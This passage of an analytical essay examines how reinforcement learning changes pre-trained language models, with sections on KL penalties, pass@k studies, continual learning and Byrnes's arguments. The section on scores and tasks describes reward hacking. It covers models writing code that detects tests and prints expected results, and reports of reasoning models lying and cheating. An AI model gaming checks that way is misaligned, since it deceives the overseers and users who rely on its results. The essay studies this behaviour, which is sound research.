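Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. They suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for training LLMs, and mention active inference as one that treats an agent as a generative model. The rat in the maze had preferences of a similar form, since its 0.9 for food came from the exponential of a reward. (The β in that formula worked the other way round, so that a larger value meant a stronger preference.)

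But the rat kept its preferences separate from its forecasts, whereas this formula multiplies the two together and the trained model stores only the product. Nobody could tell from an answer's 60% probability alone whether people usually give that answer, or whether they rarely do but it earned a reward.

So a preference can take the form of a prediction, as the idea of an optimistic prior requires, but that doesn't mean the preference came from predicting. The "evidence" in Korbak and colleagues' account comes from assuming that the model is already good at earning the reward, not from observing how people write. Somebody had to decide what that reward would be.

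### What happens without the penalty

Many developers now use a much smaller penalty or none. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the penalty as optional and left it out of their comparison of methods, as the well-known training recipes DAPO and Oat-Zero had done. Without the penalty, the exact formula no longer applies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already doubted that the Bayesian result would hold if developers instead stopped training once a model had drifted a certain distance from the original model. It added that the difference might not matter much in practice, because in one set of experiments an explicit penalty brought no extra gain in what the developers really wanted.

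Without a penalty, continued training could in principle make even a very rare right answer common, but the model has to produce it first. A model that is right 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight. If it is right one time in a million, the chance is about 8 in a million. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training stalls because the problems that most require new reasoning give the model no successes to learn from.

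The penalty did not seem to preserve variety when Yue and colleagues added it back with a coefficient of 0.001. On a single attempt the model did about as well as it had without the penalty, but it did much worse when it had 128 attempts. However, a penalty that small hardly restrains the model, since in the formula for whole answers a β of 0.001 would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Byrnes's 99%

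Steven Byrnes thinks all this later training contributes very little. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he asks why an AI carrying out a skilful plan produced one particular output. For an LLM, he writes, the answer is 99% that a person would have produced it in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is post-training. For an AI that worked like a brain, the answer would be 99% that the output was part of a plan the AI wanted to carry out because of its past and present rewards.

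He supports the first figure with partly invented numbers for a difficult proof. A network with random weights might write the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. That might rise to 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on people's or AI models' preferences, and 30% after training with automatic checks. He measures the improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. By that measure, pre-training adds about 156 bits and post-training about 8.

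Pre-training's share is 95%, not 99%, but the more serious problem is that this measure depends on the length of the answer. If a random network chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ corresponds to an answer only ten tokens long. For a proof of 500 tokens, the starting probability would be 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, and pre-training's share would rise to 99.9% without any change in what either stage taught. Most of those bits reflect spelling, grammar and staying on the subject. If we instead measured how often the model succeeds, using the same invented numbers, pre-training would raise the success rate from almost 0 to 0.1%, and post-training would raise it from 0.1% to 30%.

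Byrnes's second argument doesn't depend on these numbers. As he understands it, post-training changes the weights much less than pre-training does. Training on preferences uses far less computing power than pre-training. Training with automatic checks uses more, but he thinks most of it goes into writing answers rather than updating weights. He concludes that post-training mostly favours some of the behaviours that pre-training produced over others.

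This seems to describe the formula with the penalty reasonably well, since that formula can only multiply probabilities that already exist. But a small change to the weights can greatly change what a model does, and Byrnes says his rule of thumb might stop being true if developers scale up reinforcement learning. When he repeated the claim in early 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a commenter objected that reinforcement learning was already a growing part of LLM training, so older papers might soon stop being relevant.

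### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue and colleagues, whom Byrnes cites among his evidence, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or just makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared models before and after this training by pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

A hypothetical test with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. The original model solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second, so average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model has about a 92% chance of solving each one at least once. The trained model will almost certainly solve the first but never the second, for an average of 50%.

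Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

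Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' results, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. An original model solved 25 such problems on an easy mathematics test, and 24 of them had at least one properly reasoned solution. Programs are also hard to get right by luck, because they must pass a set of tests.

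Yue and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a model learns to predict reasoning written by a stronger model. The distilled model beat the original at every number of attempts they tested. Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation extended what a model could do in their experiments, because the stronger model's text contained successful reasoning that the learner would rarely or never have produced itself.

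*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that much longer reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also claims to exceed the original model's limits, and argues that training needs some outside structure before rewards can teach anything about the hardest problems. A curriculum could provide that structure by starting with problems the model sometimes solves. Learning those might raise its success rate on a slightly harder problem from one in a million attempts to one in a hundred, which is often enough for rewards to have an effect.

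*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines what a model can lose through reinforcement learning. It attributes the losses mainly to problems that the model usually fails but would solve with enough attempts. Training can commit the model to one way of answering and remove alternatives that occasionally worked. The paper proposes a method for keeping those alternatives, but doesn't claim that the method discovers new kinds of solution.

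These results don't necessarily conflict. Standard reinforcement learning could narrow the range of problems a model can solve, while longer or better-organised training widens it. Whether an ability is new is also partly a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before reinforcement learning can already solve it by Yue and colleagues' standard, but that is little help to someone who can't tell which of the thousand answers is right.

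### The tokens that make the difference

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in an answer the improvement arises. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of a pre-trained model with 4 billion weights. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

They then had the original model write the answers again. At each position, they compared the tokens to which the two models gave the highest probability. If the tokens matched, the original model continued as usual. If the tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, a gain equal to about nine tenths of the full improvement.

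Part of the effect came from the word "Alright", which nearly always opened the trained model's answers. Forcing the original model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Perhaps text that opens like this tends to continue with patient reasoning, so the word changes what sort of writer the model imitates. The later insertions added another 5.2 percentage points. When the researchers kept the same opening but used the original model's own most probable token wherever the two models differed, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so taking the most probable token instead of sampling explains little of the gain.

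Zhang and colleagues also tested an idea from another paper on Byrnes's list, in which Karan and Du reported nearly the same benefit without any rewards from "sharpening" the original model, which means making its probable answers even more probable. Sharpening only helps if the model already favours the right answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, cuts the right answer's probability to about 16%. A reward of 1 for the right answer, with β at 0.2, would instead raise it to 99%.

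On an easier set of problems, sharpening raised the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the model trained with rewards reached 84.4%. Sharpening gave no consistent gain on the competition problems. Under these conditions, rewards did more than exaggerate the model's existing preferences.

Each inserted token changes what the original model writes next, and the assisted answers were nearly twice as long as the original model's own, so the 4% doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed. But the original model could complete the reasoning once steered, so it had learned most of the necessary skills by imitation. With 256 attempts, the assisted model solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that training had also suppressed some useful variety.

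On this evidence, Byrnes is right that reinforcement learning mostly draws on abilities from pre-training, but the 99% figure makes its contribution sound trivial. Yue et al. and Zhang et al. both worked mainly with fairly small models on problems with a definite answer. Yue et al. suggest that longer training, or training in which a model acts and responds to the results over many turns, might produce abilities that their training didn't.

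### When the score and the task come apart

A reward depends on what the checker detects. The original model might solve a programming task honestly in 1% of attempts and cheat in another 0.1%, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. If the checker gives both a reward of 1, the formula with β at 0.2 raises honest solutions to 57% of attempts and cheating to 6%. If the task is so hard that the model solves it honestly in only 0.01% of attempts but still cheats in 0.1%, honest solutions rise to 1.3% and cheating to 13%.

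In both cases, the reward makes cheating and honest work more likely by the same factor, and cheating gains most where honest work is rarest. Without a penalty for drifting, training could settle entirely on whichever method it found first.

Byrnes describes training with automatic checks as selecting for success "by any means necessary". He notes that some early versions of this training had faulty checks, which models passed by lying and cheating. He adds that experienced users reported more lying and cheating from reasoning models than from earlier ones. He expects better checks to help but doubts that they can eliminate the problem.

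In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that its estimate of the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how METR scored the model's cheating. We would expect cheating from a model that training has pushed towards high scores. A model trained only by imitation could cheat too, since people do, but its training would not lead it to cheat more often just because cheating worked.

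Whether such a model *wants* a high score depends on the theory of desire. Even Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning, may not apply, because the developers' program supplies the score from outside the model. On the more common theory, the model wants a high score only if it tends to do whatever it believes will raise its score, including things that training never rewarded. We can't infer this tendency from the formula, because a model could learn many separate behaviors that score well without representing the score at all.

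### Whether an LLM is an active inference agent

The calculations so far treat an LLM as a predictor that rewards have altered. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that an LLM is close to being an agent even without rewards. In their view, it is an unusual active inference agent. It has a generative model and learns by reducing prediction error, so training on text is its counterpart to perception.

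Kulveit and colleagues compare an LLM to a person whose only experience is overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to a different year, place and set of speakers. If she heard someone draw a sword and threaten heretics, she would have to consider whether it came from a medieval battle, a fantasy novel or a video game. Imaginary worlds would seem as real to her as current affairs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect LLMs to present false statements as facts, and suggest that training on documents with more stable context might help.

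LLMs also act, because their output affects the world. People put it on web pages, follow its plans, feed it into other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of the consequences end up in documents that later models learn from. According to Kulveit and colleagues, LLMs mainly lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving. A person sees her hand move as she moves it, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of an LLM only about once a year, mostly without records of the previous one's effects.

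They expected developers to tighten this loop, first by letting models' output into later training data, then by training on conversations with users, and perhaps eventually by updating models continuously. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their own predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

This prediction seems doubtful for ordinary next-token training. Suppose a model often writes "mat", people copy it, and "mat" becomes easier for the next model to predict. The next model's loss is lower, but no training step strengthened the first model's choice *because* it would lower that loss. Each step adjusts the model to fit a given document. A model could still change what people write, and later models could learn from the result, but this would be a side effect unless something selected for it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast,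 credits actions for their results, provided the results affect the score.

Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues see a deeper difference, in work published in 2024. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, living things learn their generative models by interacting purposefully with their surroundings. Their knowledge rests on moving and sensing, which gives them a basic understanding of the world and a sense that things matter. An LLM first learns from records of what others did and said. Kulveit and colleagues think this difference may mostly disappear as the feedback loop between an LLM's actions and its perception of their effects tightens. They also argue that LLMs already interact with the physical world, which they distinguish from having a tangible body.

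### What tools change

An LLM with tools can run a program, read the error message and try again, so it perceives the effects of its actions within seconds. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) tested agents of this kind in a copy of Gmail. An agent might have to create a label, rename it and put it on a particular email. Each step depended on what the agent had done before, and a program checked the state of the app instead of relying on the agent's report.

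The agents kept a record of their earlier steps in the context. This gave them the loop that Kulveit and colleagues said was missing, but only within a single task and without changing the weights. The record alone wasn't enough for them to learn from one task to the next. An agent with 32 billion weights completed 46.5% of three-step tasks when it also kept written guidance drawn from its earlier attempts, compared with 32.4% when it didn't. An agent with 8 billion weights couldn't complete any task longer than one step until the researchers trained it to imitate a stronger agent. It then completed 40% of three-step tasks, 20% of five-step tasks and 6.7% of ten-step tasks.

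Tools therefore weaken the claim that LLMs are passive, but Pezzulo and colleagues' objection still partly holds. Although the agent can discover that it failed to rename the label, it has no body that needs the label the way a rat's body needs salt, so any preference for success has to come from its training or instructions.

### Whether imitation can teach a model to keep learning

Tool-using agents usually work with fixed weights, while a person's brain changes as she works. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation can't give agents this kind of continual learning. He uses the term for lasting changes, each building on earlier ones, that let a learner think in ways it couldn't before, rather than just keep track of more information. Somebody who spends twenty years becoming an expert learns this way.

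He imagines a network that learns to predict every move of another program as that program learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning. The network is trained on the program's whole history, from random moves to skilled play. Its developers then freeze the network's weights and let it play.

1. The network can probably play as the program did at any stage in the record.
2. To keep improving beyond the end of the record, it would have to work out how further learning would change the program.
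3. The program improves by changing its weights over millions of steps. The network would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its temporary activity.
4. No realistic network could do this, so the practical way to get the results of a long learning process is to run the process itself.

The same would apply to imitating people. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that an LLM can imitate both Joe today and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of mathematics). He doubts it can imitate the change from one to the other well enough to learn a subject that isn't in its training data.

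A commenter there objected that this is a failure to imitate people properly, not a limit on imitation, because people invent things and a perfect imitator would too. Byrnes accepts this for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. His argument is therefore about the networks developers can build, and it depends on how much those networks can do without changing their weights.

The main reply is that an LLM can write notes. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence before it produces a token. But each token then becomes part of its input, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out a far longer chain of reasoning. It could work out a new idea, write a clear explanation and use the explanation later.

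Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, then given a textbook on the subject in its context. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Learning about matrices changes a student's brain before the student reads the next chapter, but the LLM's weights stay the same. Each time it produces a token, it has to make sense of the textbook within the same number of layers. Byrnes thinks its notes don't help, because they are more text that it has to understand in the same way.

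This seems too strong. A model also stores internal activity from the text it has read and can use it when reading the next sentence. A well-chosen explanation might let its early layers recognise a new concept, leaving the later layers to build on it. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that help it later. But only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Nobody has shown that notes can make up for this limit over months of work in a new field.

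Another answer is to update the weights by training an LLM on what it works out in its context. Byrnes doesn't deny that weight updates could produce continual learning, but he thinks imitation wouldn't be what made it work. He imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with no new information from outside. There would have to be some way to choose which of their ideas to keep. If the choice rested only on the LLMs' own judgment, he expects their errors would accumulate. He thinks it would have to depend on whether the ideas worked, so learning from consequences would gradually replace the influence of human text.

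Part of the disagreement is about what "continual learning" means. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, uses the term for changes to a model's weights, but also for memory systems, libraries of skills and changes to the model's instructions. Harrington and colleagues tested several of these approaches on the same 8-billion-weight model and compared them by what the model could do after each stage of learning.

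In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that rewrote the model's instructions improved its finance score by almost 40%, but the model lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. Only a method that changed the weights while training the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

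Another test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The method that had kept old skills well did badly here and damaged the model's knowledge of facts that hadn't changed. Rewriting the instructions taught the most new facts, but also made the model somewhat worse on the old ones. Reinforcement learning brought a small average gain without the same damage. It did poorly in a third test, where the model had to predict share prices from company reports and the rewards were mostly noise.

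Harrington and colleagues conclude that instructions and notes alone are not enough in most of these situations. This supports Byrnes's view that a model's weights sometimes have to change, although larger models, or models that reason before answering, might make better use of notes. Two of the weight-changing methods used imitation, so continued imitation can also add knowledge when somebody supplies new data. None of the tests required a model to build a new set of concepts from scratch, as a student of linear algebra does, so they did not test Byrnes's stronger claim about what notes can never do.
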